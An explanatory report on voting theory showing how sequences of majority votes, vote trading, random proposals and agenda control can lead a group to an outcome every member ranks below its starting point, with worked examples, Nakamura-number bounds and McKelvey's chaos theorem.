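# How a series of majority votes can lead a group to an outcome every member rejects

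## What it takes for majority votes to end where nobody wants to be

Groups that govern themselves usually decide one question at a time. A parliament amends a law and a few years later amends it again. A housing cooperative votes on the roof in March and on the lift in June. Software agents that share a budget may vote on each change to their spending. In each vote, members start from the current situation and decide only whether to change it.

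A group can approve every change in a series by majority vote and still end with an outcome that every member ranks below the starting point. Requiring more members to support each change than oppose it does not prevent this.

Social choice theorists, who study how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, have known this for decades. The first of five paradoxes in Fishburn's *Paradoxes of voting* (1974) is closely related to the problem. It shows that a sequence of majority votes can pick a winner that every voter likes less than some other option.

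### Three proposals that pass and leave everyone poorer

Suppose a three-member group votes on three proposals in turn. The first gives members 1 and 2 one unit of money each and costs member 3 four units. The second costs member 2 four units instead, and the third costs member 1 four units, with the other two members again gaining one unit each. Each member votes for any proposal that leaves them better off.

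| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| After proposal 1 (+1, +1, −4) | +1 | +1 | −4 | 1 and 2 |
| After proposal 2 (+1, −4, +1) | +2 | −3 | −3 | 1 and 3 |
| After proposal 3 (−4, +1, +1) | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 and 3 |

All three proposals pass by two votes to one, and every member ends up two units worse off. This happens because each proposal gives out two units in total and takes away four, so the group loses two units each time one passes.

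Each member votes sensibly in each individual vote. Before the third vote, members 2 and 3 are both at −3, and passing the proposal brings them up to −2. Voting no would not recover what they lost earlier. Each member is also on the winning side in two of the three votes, so no one would find a reason to complain in the voting record until the totals are added up.

Requiring a larger majority does not remove the problem. *Strategies of Voting in Stochastic Environment* (2009) reports a result from around 1970 that, for any distribution of wealth, there is a series of proposals that each enrich 99% of the members but together make every member very poor. The proposals dispossess the members one after another. For example, in a group of 100, each proposal could give one unit to each of 99 members and take 101 units from the remaining one, a different member each time. After 100 proposals, every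 member has gained 99 units and lost 101, again a net loss of 2.

### What counts as drift

The *status quo* is the state in force when a proposal comes to a vote. In a *majority vote*, the proposal replaces the status quo if more than half of the members vote for it; otherwise, the status quo stays in force. Each successful proposal therefore changes the status quo for the next vote. In the example, members chose between the second proposal and the state the first had produced, and the original position was no longer an option.

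The *reference state* is the earlier state, usually the starting state, to which the present one is compared. A state is *Pareto-dominated* (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) when every member prefers the same available alternative to it. *Drift* is a sequence of steps, each approved under the group's voting rule, that ends in a state every member ranks below the starting state.

Members' preferences can change during the voting, and a group may come to like an outcome it once dreaded. Unless stated otherwise, this definition uses the preferences members held at the start.

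Drift requires every member to prefer the starting point to the final outcome, so many bad outcomes don't qualify. Suppose the three members had stopped after the second proposal. Two of them would each be three units worse off than at the start, and member 1 would be two units better off. Most people would call that a poor result, since the group would have lost four units in total, but it isn't drift because member 1 would not want the votes undone. The advantage of the strict definition is that no one has to weigh one member's gain against another's loss to see that the sequence failed the group.

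### The same result from rankings alone

The example with money might suggest that drift depends on the size of the losses, on members losing four when they lose and gaining only one when they gain. It doesn't need amounts at all. Suppose there are four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three members who rank them, from best to worst, as follows:

- Member 1: *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*
- Member 2: *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*
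- Member 3: *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*

The group starts at *c*. Someone proposes *b*, then *a*, then *d*.

| Vote | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* against *c* | *b* | *b* | *c* | *b* passes, 2 to 1 |
| *a* against *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *a* passes, 2 to 1 |
| *d* against *a* | *a* | *d* | *d* | *d* passes, 2 to 1 |

The group now has *d*. All three members rank *d* below *c*, where they began.

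Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, uses the same rankings, order of votes and outcome, but labels the options with different letters. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, apply the example to a large population in which a third of the voters hold each ranking, so every majority is two thirds. They trace the example to a 1988 work by Moulin.

This is the money example with the money removed. Call the starting position in the first table *c*, the position after one proposal *b*, the position after two *a* and the final one *d*. Member 1 then has 0 at *c*, +1 at *b*, +2 at *a* and −2 at *d*, which gives the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. The totals of the other two members produce the other two rankings. Each member moves up one place twice and falls three places once, and these changes in rank replace the gains and losses of money in the first example.

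Every member ranks *d* directly below *c*, as if it were a slightly worse version of *c*. The other three options form a cycle, because a majority prefers *b* to *c*, a majority prefers *a* to *b*, and a majority prefers *c* to *a*. A group that starts at *c* and follows these majorities moves to *b*, then to *a*, then back to *c*. If *d* replaces *c* in the last vote, the group ends at *d*, which every member ranks below the starting point. Two of the three members still vote for *d* because they rank *a* even lower.

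Whether the group drifts depends on where it starts. If the same three members start at *b* and vote on *c*, *a* and *d* in that order, the first proposal fails, the other two pass, and the group again ends at *d*. This outcome is Pareto-dominated, since everyone prefers *c*. But member 3 ranks *d* above *b* and is better off than at the start, so the group has not drifted. Fishburn's first paradox covers both cases, while drift is the narrower case in which everyone prefers the option the group started with.

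### How many steps drift needs

Both examples took three votes, which is the minimum under simple majority rule except in some very small groups. A short argument shows why, and it also gives the minimum for every other voting threshold.

The argument depends on members' preferences being *transitive*, meaning that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. If a member voted for every approved step in a sequence because he or she preferred each proposal to the status quo, then by transitivity that member prefers the end state to the starting state. But in a drift every member ranks the end state below the start, so no member can have voted for every step for that reason.

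The *approving coalition* of a step is the set of members who vote for it. The conclusion is that no member belongs to every approving coalition in a drift. In both examples, the coalitions were members 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3.

Under simple majority, two steps are not enough to lead a group to an outcome that every member likes less than the starting point. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because each contains more than half of the group. That member approved both steps and so prefers the result to the starting point. Three majorities need not have a member in common, so three steps can be enough. Three steps pass through four different states, which is why the example above has four options. Nehring and colleagues describe it as well known that majority votes cannot override a unanimous preference when there are only three options.

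The general version replaces "more than half" with a fixed number of votes. Let the group have *n* members and let a proposal need *q* votes to pass. Each approving coalition then leaves out at most *n* − *q* members. For the coalitions to have no common member, every one of the *n* members must be missing from at least one of them. With *k* steps there are at most *k*(*n* − *q*) absences to go round, so *k*(*n* − *q*) must be at least *n*, and the number of steps must be at least

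*n* / (*n* − *q*), rounded up to a whole number.

This quantity is called the *Nakamura number* of the voting rule, after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura. It is the smallest number of coalitions, each large enough to pass a step, that have no member common to all of them. Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, give the same formula and credit it to work by Ferejohn and Grether, Peleg, and Nakamura himself in the 1970s. Their example is a committee of five in which three votes suffice, so the formula gives 5/2, rounded up to 3. Members 1, 2 and 3 can pass one proposal and members 3, 4 and 5 another, but member 3 belongs to both coalitions. Adding a third coalition of members 1, 2, 4 and 5 leaves no member common to all three.

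The formula rules out a shorter drift, but we still need to show that one of exactly this length can occur. Suppose the members are divided into as many groups as the Nakamura number, each with at most *n* − *q* people. Each step burdens a different group and gives everyone else one unit. At least *q* people are outside the burdened group, so the step passes. If each member of that group loses one unit more than the total number of steps, everyone is at −2 once every group has had its turn. The loss is four units with three groups, as in the opening example, and eleven with ten groups.

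For a group of 100 the minimum works out as follows.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Shortest possible drift |
|---|---|
| 51 | 3 steps |
| 67 | 4 steps |
| 75 | 4 steps |
| 90 | 10 steps |
| 99 | 100 steps |
| 100 | none |

As the majority required to pass a proposal rises, the minimum number of rounds needed to reach an outcome every member rejects increases, slowly at first and then very fast. Under a unanimity rule, the group cannot reach such an outcome on these assumptions, because every member approves every step and therefore prefers the end to the start.

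Under simple majority, the minimum is three steps for nearly every group size. One exception is a group of four, where a majority requires three votes and the minimum is four steps. In a group of two, a majority has to be unanimous.

### Exceptions that matter in practice

The formula compares the votes needed to pass a proposal with the total number of members, including those absent, but many bodies require only a majority of the votes cast. If two members of a committee of five are absent, two votes can carry a proposal, and the minimum number of steps drops to 5/3 rounded up, or two. For example, members 1 and 2 pass something that harms the other three while 4 and 5 are absent, and at the next meeting 3 and 4 pass something that harms 1, 2 and 5. Low attendance thus removes the modest protection that overlapping majorities offer. Two steps can also be enough where half the votes carry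 a proposal, or where one member can make certain changes alone and others can make changes without that member.

When votes are weighted, as in companies whose shareholders vote by number of shares, the formula (with total weight in place of the number of members) still gives a lower limit, but the true minimum can be higher. Freixas and Kurz construct a case with ten voters of weight 9, four of weight 2 and two of weight 1, where a proposal needs 90 of the 100 points. The formula gives ten steps, but the Nakamura number is eleven because the voters can't be divided into ten groups of 10 points each.

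If every change needs one particular member's consent, that member belongs to every approving coalition, so these coalitions always have a member in common. Freixas and Kurz show that the Nakamura number is infinite exactly when someone has such a veto, and that otherwise it is never larger than the number of members. A single veto therefore rules out drift as completely as unanimity does. This should give the other members little reassurance, because it guarantees only that the veto-holder prefers the end state to the starting point, and the others may all have lost heavily. The strict definition of drift leaves out such losses, though a group would certainly care about them.

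### How likely such a sequence is

A drift of three steps is possible but not necessarily common. With three members and four options, each member must vote against exactly one of the three steps. This requirement, together with everyone's preference for the start over the end, fixes all three rankings, so the example above is the only one possible, apart from the names of the members and options. Changing those names produces 144 of the 13,824 possible combinations of strict rankings, or one in 96. The group must also begin at the right option and take the other three in the right order, which at random happens once in 24 tries. If the rankings are random too, the overall chance is one in 2,304.

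Fishburn simulated voters with random rankings and similarly concluded that the most extreme forms of his paradoxes are very unlikely to occur in practice.

These figures apply to a handful of fixed options and to preferences without any pattern. Real proposals often have a pattern, which the person drafting them may have chosen. *Strategies of Voting in Stochastic Environment* notes that when voters follow narrow interests, those with priority in formulating proposals can easily manipulate the result. Such a person needs only one bad path to exist, even if bad paths are rare among random ones.

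A long series of votes can also end badly for everyone without a manipulator. Malyshev and Chebotarev (2017), in *On Optimal Group Claims at Voting in a Stochastic Environment*, study a model in which proposals are generated at random and the members vote on each one. They describe a "pit of losses", in which a series of democratic decisions can systematically take a society to states that all its voters find unacceptable. According to Chebotarev (2024), this happens in a markedly unfavourable environment, where majority decisions harm society on average and rejecting every proposal without a vote would serve it better. This is compatible with Fishburn's result, because a single short run through four options seldom goes wrong for everybody, whereas over a long run of mostly harmful proposals the losses can reach each member in turn.

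### What the argument takes for granted

The argument for the minimum number of steps depends on the claim that a member who approves every step must prefer the end to the start. This claim requires transitive preferences and honest voting. A member who trades votes or plans several moves ahead may approve a step they dislike. Two other conditions are easier to overlook.

The formula assumes that members' preferences stay the same. For example, a member might rank the starting state first, a moderate change second and a radical change third, and the moderate change might pass against this member's vote. Living with that change alters the member's preferences, and the radical change now looks attractive. If the same thing happens to enough others, the group can reach a state that all of them would have refused at the start. A member who welcomes the first step can even vote yes throughout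 and still end in a state he or she originally ranked last. The coalitions then have members in common, and the formula no longer sets a minimum.

Members also have to know what they are voting for. If everyone believes that a step will gain them one unit when it will lose them one, the step passes without opposition and everyone is worse off after a single vote. Requiring unanimity does not protect members against shared errors or against changes in their preferences as the votes proceed. The entry "none" in the table above holds only for members who judge consequences correctly and whose preferences do not change.

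A group that reaches the bad state does not necessarily stay there. In both examples, a motion to restore the starting position would pass by three votes to none at any time after the last step. If the group is free to go back, one more vote corrects the mistake, provided somebody thinks to compare the present with the reference state and is entitled to propose a return. The correction may not last, because once *c* is back in force, *b* can defeat it again. The group is not free to go back if the money has gone or if earlier decisions bind it. In the version that Nehring and colleagues analyse, the voters build a collective ranking from pairwise votes and never get to choose between *c* and *d*, since the three earlier decisions already place *d* above *c*.

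## Small gains for most, large losses for a few

Under majority rule, the result depends only on how many people are on each side, regardless of how much they gain or lose. A group can therefore keep approving proposals that cause more total loss than gain, as in the opening example.

When the losses rotate, each member gains from most votes but occasionally loses more than all those gains combined, so everyone ends up worse off. This can happen without anyone planning it or changing their mind. If the same people lost every time, the others would come out ahead, and the group would not reach an outcome that every member rejects.

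### A hundred farmers and their roads

The economist Gordon Tullock described a case of this kind in a 1959 article. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) developed it further in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. At the time, most economists and almost all political scientists strongly supported majority voting, according to Charles Rowley's introduction to Tullock's collection *Virginia Political Economy* (2004).

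A hundred farmers live in a township where four or five of them depend on each local road to reach the highway. Any farmer can propose a repair, and if a majority approves it, all hundred share the cost through their taxes. If they voted on each repair separately and made no deals, they would repair nothing, because about 95 of them would be paying for a road they don't use.

So the farmers on one road promise to vote for repairs to other roads in return for votes for their own. A repair needs 51 votes, so each farmer weighs the benefit of a better road against his share of the cost of all the roads in his own bargain. But other farmers strike bargains with different partners, and he has to help pay for those roads too. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the township spends considerably more on each road than makes sense even for the farmers who live on it.

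They put no figures on the benefits, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers on each. Each repair costs every farmer in the township one unit and is worth 12 units to each of the five who use the road, so it costs 100 units in total and brings in 60. If the roads form a ring, and the farmers on each road trade support with those on the five nearest roads on either side, every repair gets 55 votes and passes. Each farmer pays 11 units for the repairs he votes for and gains 12, a net gain of one. But he also pays nine units for the repairs he votes against, so he ends up eight units worse off than if no roads had been repaired.

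Refusing to bargain would leave a farmer worse off. If the five farmers on one road pulled out and the others found new partners, each of the five would pay 19 units for other people's roads and get nothing for their own.

Whether overspending becomes drift depends on how much the repairs are worth. If the benefit were higher, say 25 units per farmer, the same bargains would leave each farmer five units better off than no repairs at all. Buchanan and Tullock argue that almost all farmers do worse than they would in a township where everyone judged all roads by the standard they would set for their own. They don't claim that the farmers end up worse off than they started.

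A farmer might foresee where the bargaining leads and decide not to start. Buchanan and Tullock reply that restraint works only if all the farmers show it and trust one another to keep showing it. In the meantime, whoever bargains first profits.

### Trading votes in a committee

Riker and Brams (1973) argued more generally, in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, that vote trading can leave every member of a legislature worse off. Two members who trade votes both gain, but their trade can harm members who took no part in it. When everybody trades, each member's losses from other members' trades can exceed the gains from their own.

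Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977) sets out the conditions Riker and Brams had in mind. The two traders disagree on two motions, and each is winning one and losing the other. Each cares more about the motion they are losing and has a decisive vote on the motion they are winning.

A hypothetical committee of three illustrates such a trade. Only member 1 wants motion A and only member 2 wants motion B, so both motions fail by two votes to one if everyone votes honestly.

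| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion A passes | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Motion B passes | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Both pass | +1 | +1 | −4 |

Members 1 and 2 agree to vote for each other's motion, and both pass. The bottom row matches the first proposal in the opening example. If members 1 and 3 make a similar deal over two more motions, and members 2 and 3 over another two, all three members finish at −2. A member who refused to trade while the other two went ahead would finish at −4.

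Riker and Brams hoped to explain a failure that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had described in 1935. American tariff laws were supposed to protect a few deserving industries, but legislators extended protection so widely that the policy no longer made sense.

Vote trading can also prevent harmful decisions. In the opening example, member 3 could have defeated the first proposal by promising to vote with member 1 on something else. Buchanan and Tullock defend vote trading largely because it lets people with strong feelings outweigh a majority that barely cares. Riker and Brams also think occasional trades probably do good, but they attribute the paradox to systematic trading.

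Some experimental evidence supports the paradox. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) cites laboratory work by McKelvey and Ordeshook from 1980, which found that vote trading led some groups to outcomes that were worse for everyone.

Uslaner and Davis (1975) find that the vote-trading paradox also holds when motions need unanimous approval. This is consistent with the earlier result that unanimity prevents drift, because the paradox is measured against what honest voting would have produced, while drift is measured against the starting state. Under unanimity, trades can leave members worse off than honest voting would have, but still better off than at the start.

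A majority can support each proposal on its own merits, whatever happens to the others, so members can reach this outcome without voting their way round a cycle. But there is a cycle among whole packages of decisions. In the opening example, a majority prefers each longer package to the one before it, yet everyone prefers passing nothing to passing all three proposals. In 1971, Hillinger published an example in which separate majorities on three issues produce a package that every voter likes less than its exact opposite. He believed the example contained no cycle, but Miller shows that he missed one because he did not compare all the packages.

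### Proposals that arrive at random

Everyone can lose even if nobody bargains. The "pit of losses" mentioned earlier comes from the ViSE (Voting in Stochastic Environment) model, in which proposals arise at random and members vote based only on what they would gain or lose.

*Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment* (Malyshev, 2019) describes the simplest version. Each of *n* members has some capital, which can also stand for well-being in general. A proposal assigns each member a gain or a loss, drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Members vote for the proposal if they would gain from it and against it otherwise. If the share of votes in favour exceeds the acceptance threshold, each member's capital changes by the proposed amount. Otherwise, nothing changes. In either case, the group then votes on the next proposal.

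*The Optimal Majority Threshold as a Function of the Variation Coefficient* (Chebotarev, Malyshev and colleagues, 2018) credits A. V. Malishevski with first showing, in 1969, that a series of self-interested votes can end extremely badly for all the voters. Mirkin's book *Group Choice* (1979) describes Malishevski's work. The ViSE model can be used to calculate the average outcome when nobody selects the proposals.

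Let *p* be the probability that a proposal benefits a given member, *G* the average size of a gain and *L* the average size of a loss. Suppose exactly *x* members would gain. All members are alike in this model, so any one of them has a chance of *x*/*n* of being a winner and gaining *G* on average, and a chance of 1 − *x*/*n* of losing *L*. To get the expected gain per vote, multiply the average result by the probability of having exactly *x* winners, and add up these products for every *x* large enough to pass:

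expected gain per vote = sum of [(*x*/*n*)·*G* − (1 − *x*/*n*)·*L*] · *P*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) = *n*! / (*x*! (*n* − *x*)!) · *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ is the chance of *x* successes in *n* independent attempts. This result is the first theorem in Malyshev, in slightly different notation, and it holds for any distribution that has an average.

The part in square brackets is negative when winners make up less than *L*/(*G* + *L*) of the group. If gains and losses are equally large on average, this threshold is one half, and a simple majority passes only proposals that benefit the group. If losses are larger, the threshold is above one half, and proposals that pass narrowly can do more harm than good.

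Three members are enough to see this. Suppose each proposal gives each member an equal chance of gaining one unit or losing four.

| Members who gain | Probability | Average change per member if it passes | Passes by majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | +1 | Yes |
| 2 | 3/8 | −2/3 | Yes |
| 1 | 3/8 | −7/3 | No |
| 0 | 1/8 | −4 | No |

Under majority rule, each member's expected change per vote is 1/8 × 1 − 3/8 × 2/3 = −0.125 units, so a stock of 10 units lasts about 80 votes on average. If proposals need unanimous support, only those in the first row pass, and each member gains 0.125 units per vote on average.

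Majority voting is still better for the members than accepting every proposal, when each would lose 1.5 units per vote. But they would be better off rejecting everything.

Half of all proposals pass, and each member gains from three quarters of those, so a member might not notice the problem for some time. Members still lose overall, because one loss cancels four gains and gains are only three times as common as losses.

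Although members lose on average, a member can still be ahead after many votes. The chance of this is nearly one in four after 80 votes and, if members can go into debt, about one in a hundred after 800. A long enough run of votes will almost certainly leave all three worse off.

### The pit of losses

Most of the research on the model uses gains and losses that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The results then depend on the ratio of the distribution's mean to its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. A negative ratio means that proposals do more harm than good on average.

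For 21 members and simple majority, Malyshev finds that the expected gain is clearly negative when this ratio lies between −0.85 and −0.266, the range called the pit of losses. Above −0.266, majority voting filters out enough bad proposals for members to gain on average. Below −0.85, members still lose, but very little, because proposals hardly ever pass. The lower limit is a matter of judgement, and Chebotarev and colleagues put it at −0.9.

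At a ratio of −0.4, about 7% of proposals get the 11 votes they need, according to the formula. Proposals with 13 or more supporters benefit the group, but 87% of those that pass have only 11 or 12 supporters, and these harm it. Members lose an average of 0.0044 standard deviations per vote, which adds up to 4.4 over a thousand proposals.

Chebotarev and colleagues find that the pit is deepest with seven members and becomes shallower and narrower as the group grows beyond that. Above about 20 members, quadrupling the group's size roughly halves both the depth and the width. The pit is also shallower when the number of members is even, because a majority then has to win by at least two votes.

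The depth of the pit also depends on the distribution. Malyshev compares four and finds the deepest pit with the uniform distribution, in which every amount within a fixed range is equally likely. The Laplace distribution and a symmetrical version of the Pareto distribution, which both produce extreme values more often than the bell curve, show no discernible pit. Gains under these two become rarer as conditions get worse, but their average size does not shrink. Large losses do little damage in the long run if the gains are nearly as large.

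### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that each member's gain or loss is independent of everyone else's. If all members gained or lost together, a majority would approve only proposals that helped everyone.

Independence also explains why large groups do so well in the model. If each of a thousand people has an independent 40% chance of gaining from a proposal, more than half of them are very unlikely to gain. But people usually write real proposals to win a majority. Suppose every proposal in the three-member example benefited two members and harmed one chosen at random. Every proposal would pass, and the average loss would rise from 0.125 to two thirds of a unit per vote. Groups of any size can lose this way, as the 99% example in the previous section shows.

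The result also depends on how bad the proposals are on average. When their mean is zero, majority voting among 21 members yields an average gain of about 0.07 standard deviations per vote, according to an approximation by Chebotarev and colleagues. Malyshev believes researchers could estimate the ratio of mean to spread for real groups, but he offers no estimate. The model therefore shows that majority voting can produce steady losses, but not how often it does. A group that knows it faces mostly bad proposals can raise the share of votes needed to pass one.

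Some members may not vote purely for themselves. Malyshev and Chebotarev consider a society of 100 in which 50 people vote as a bloc and the rest vote individually. Each person loses an average of one unit per proposal, with a standard deviation of 10. If the bloc supports every proposal with a positive average gain for its members, it maximizes its own gain, but the other 50 people lose more than it gains. If it requires an average gain of slightly more than 0.2 units, the society as a whole stops losing. The society as a whole does best when the bloc requires an average gain of one unit, although the bloc's members then gain less.

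Finally, the model does not allow the winners to compensate the losers. If two members gain one unit each and a third loses four, the winners couldn't make up the loss even by giving away everything they gained. If they gained three units each, they could give the third member four and still keep one each. A rule requiring full compensation would therefore block the harmful proposals and let the useful ones through. Buchanan and Tullock likewise trace the problem to a rule that makes the minority accept majority decisions without compensation. In practice, the group would need to know how much each person had lost, and people would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

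### Voting on which game to play

In the ViSE model, a decision changes how much capital members have but not what later proposals offer. *Inefficiency of voting in Parrondo games* (Dinís and Parrondo, 2014) studies a case in which it affects both. In each round, a large group of players votes on which of two games to play against a casino, and then each member plays the chosen game separately for a stake of one euro.

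In game A, the chance of winning is slightly below one half. In game B, it is slightly below one tenth if the player's amount of money is a multiple of three, and slightly below three quarters otherwise. A player who plays only A or only B loses money in the long run, but switching between them, even at random, produces a profit. This is called Parrondo's paradox.

Suppose each player votes for the game that gives them the better chance of winning the next round. Those whose money is a multiple of three vote for A, and everyone else votes for B. While the group plays B, the share of players who want A settles at about 5/13, or 38%. B therefore wins every vote, and the group keeps playing a losing game.

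In each round of B, about 62% of the players can expect to gain roughly half a euro, while the other 38% can expect to lose about 80 cents. Across the group, these gains and losses almost cancel out, and the casino's small advantage turns the total into a loss. When each chance of winning is half a percentage point below one half, one tenth or three quarters, the expected loss averages about 0.9 cents per player per round. Choosing the game by tossing a coin would bring an average gain of about 1.6 cents.

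Tossing a coin does better because the group then sometimes plays A. Playing A loses a little money immediately, but it reduces the share of players whose money is a multiple of three, which makes the next round of B more profitable. A majority would never choose A for that reason if everyone voted with only the next round in mind.

Small groups can avoid the problem. A single player who always chooses the better game does very well, and in groups of about 20 or fewer, chance often gives A a majority. In Dinís and Parrondo's simulations, voting starts to lose money somewhere between 50 and 100 players. In the ViSE model, by contrast, the losses shrink as large groups get larger.

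In *Collective decision making and paradoxical games* (2014), Parrondo, Dinis and colleagues remove the casino's advantage, so that each game is fair on its own. With simple majority voting, the average gain then falls towards zero as the group grows. But the group keeps making money if it plays A whenever at least 36% of the players vote for A.

A very large group can also do well by choosing, in each round, the game with the higher average return, which reflects both how many players stand to gain or lose and how much. This earns about 6.8 cents per player per round. But Parrondo and colleagues warn that their results are very sensitive to the rules. If players can also draw, leaving their money unchanged, even this method stops making a profit in very large groups.

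## Majority cycles and control of the agenda

If, as before, members vote honestly and keep the same preferences, they would unanimously pass a motion to return to the starting state after a drift. That vote would complete a majority cycle, a set of options in which each loses to another. A group whose majority preferences contain no cycle therefore cannot drift.

If there is a cycle, the outcome depends heavily on the *agenda setter*, the person who decides which proposals the group votes on and in what order.

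### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher, discovered majority cycles in the eighteenth century. The smallest example has three voters, who rank three options from best to worst:

- Voter 1: *x*, *y*, *z*
- Voter 2: *y*, *z*, *x*
- Voter 3: *z*, *x*, *y*

Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*. Whichever option the group adopts, a majority prefers another. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other in a two-way vote, and this group has none.

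The agenda setter can then choose the result by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose the group votes on two options and the winner faces the third. Whichever option enters last wins, so a setter who wants *x* should start with *y* against *z*. If *x* faces *y* first, *x* wins that vote but loses the next one to *z*.

Miller gives an example from the US Congress of the 1950s. Adam Clayton Powell, a representative from New York, regularly proposed adding a ban on racial discrimination to bills that offered the states federal money for education. Northern Democrats ranked the amended bill first, then the original bill, then no bill. Southern Democrats, who supported segregation, ranked the original bill first, then no bill, then the amended bill. Republicans ranked no bill first, then the amended bill, then the original bill. No bloc had a majority.

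With these preferences, Northern Democrats and Republicans pass the amendment, and Southern Democrats and Republicans then defeat the amended bill. Congress ends up with no bill, although a majority would rather have the plain bill. The political scientist William Riker presented this as a real majority cycle, but Gerry Mackie disputes many of Riker's examples.

Going round a cycle does not in itself make everyone worse off. Miller illustrates this with three ways of dividing ten units among three members: (3, 3, 4), (4, 4, 2) and (2, 5, 3). A majority prefers the second division to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Because every division adds up to ten, none can give every member less than another division would.

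But if the group ends the cycle by adopting (2.9, 2.9, 3.9) instead of (3, 3, 4), members 1 and 3 still gain from that last step, yet all three members end up 0.1 units below where they started. An outsider could collect the missing 0.3 units each time the group repeated the cycle.

### How often cycles occur

Each of three voters can rank three options in six ways, which makes 216 combinations. Twelve of them produce a cycle, so if the rankings are random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%. It rises to about 8% with 11 voters and approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

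The number of options matters much more. Miller puts the chance that a very large group of voters has no Condorcet winner at about 50% for 11 options and 85% for 50 options.

A group can have a Condorcet winner and still have a cycle among the other options, so the chance of at least one cycle is higher than the chance of having no Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that with three or more voters and random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. Their options are possible answers from a language model, but the theorem applies to options of any kind. They prove a similar result when some options tend to be more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

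But random rankings are close to a worst case. Miller notes that cycles become much rarer if voters have even a slight tendency to see the options as lying along a line. Researchers have found few clear examples in practice, partly because most elections and polls record only first choices. Full rankings occasionally reveal cycles, but these rarely involve the leading options. Miller does expect cycles to be common when a group divides money or combines several projects into packages, as in the previous section's examples.

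### Decisions with more than one dimension

Suppose the options lie along a line, such as possible levels of spending, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. These preferences are called *single-peaked*, and the economist Duncan Black showed that they rule out cycles. The median voter has no more than half of the other voters on either side, and when the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

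A second dimension usually removes this protection. Suppose a committee decides how much to spend on schools and how much on roads, so that each option is a point on a plane. Each voter has a favourite, called an *ideal point*, and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) describes when such a committee has a point that nothing can beat. A *median line* is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. A point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. This takes an unusual balance, for example one voter at the point itself and the others in pairs on directly opposite sides of it. Moving one of the paired voters sideways is enough to upset the balance.

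Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if every point loses a majority vote to some other point, any two points belong to a common majority cycle. A finite series of majority votes can therefore lead from any starting point to any other point, including one that everybody dislikes.

McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends this to voters who do not judge options simply by distance. It requires only that preferences vary continuously and that no two voters have the same preferences in the neighbourhood of any point. Except under extremely restrictive conditions, cycles can then be expected to cover almost the whole space, and agendas can lead to virtually any point, even Pareto-dominated ones. Norman Schofield had already extended the original theorem in 1978 to concave preferences, under which a compromise between two equally good options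 is never worse than either.

McKelvey's result also applies to other voting rules, provided that whenever the members split into two camps, one camp has enough votes to decide. A two-thirds rule does not qualify, because if the members split 60 to 40, neither camp can pass anything.

### Three votes that lead away from the centre

Three voters are enough to show how such a series works. Their ideal points are the corners of a triangle with sides of length one: voter 1 is at (0, 0), voter 2 at (1, 0) and voter 3 at (0.5, 0.866). The group starts at the centre of the triangle, 0.577 from each ideal point.

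The agenda setter reflects the status quo across one side of the triangle. The two voters at the ends of that side are equally far from the status quo and its reflection. A proposal slightly short of the reflection is closer to both of them than the status quo is, so they vote for it. The new policy is further from the third voter than the status quo was.

The setter does this three times, using the side between voters 1 and 2, then the side between 2 and 3, and finally the side between 1 and 3. The table shows the distances at the exact mirror images.

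| | Position | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.29) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | |
| After vote 1 | (0.50, −0.29) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 1 and 2 |
| After vote 2 | (1.50, 0.29) | 1.53 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 2 and 3 |
| After vote 3 | (−0.50, 1.44) | 1.53 | 2.08 | 1.15 | 1 and 3 |

If each proposal goes only 99% of the way to the mirror image, all three pass, and the final outcome is 1.50, 2.05 and 1.12 away from the voters' ideal points. For every voter, that is nearly twice the starting distance or more. As in this report's opening example, each voter gains a little from two votes and loses a lot from the third.

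The setter can continue in the same way. After six votes, the group is about three units from the centre, and every six votes after that move it about three units farther away.

### How far one vote can take a group

McKelvey's theorem leaves open how many votes a setter needs. Feld and colleagues answer this using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If all median lines meet at one point, the yolk has a radius of zero and that point is unbeaten. In the triangle, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside, with a radius of 0.289.

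If the yolk has radius *r*, a single vote can move the group at most 2*r* further from the yolk's centre. A proposal beats the status quo only if it lies between the status quo and its mirror image in the median line at right angles to the move. That line passes within *r* of the yolk's centre, so the centre is at most 2*r* from its own mirror image. Reflection preserves distances, so if the status quo is *d* from the centre, its image is also *d* from the centre's image. The status quo's image is therefore at most *d* + 2*r* from the centre, and so is any proposal that lies between it and the status quo.

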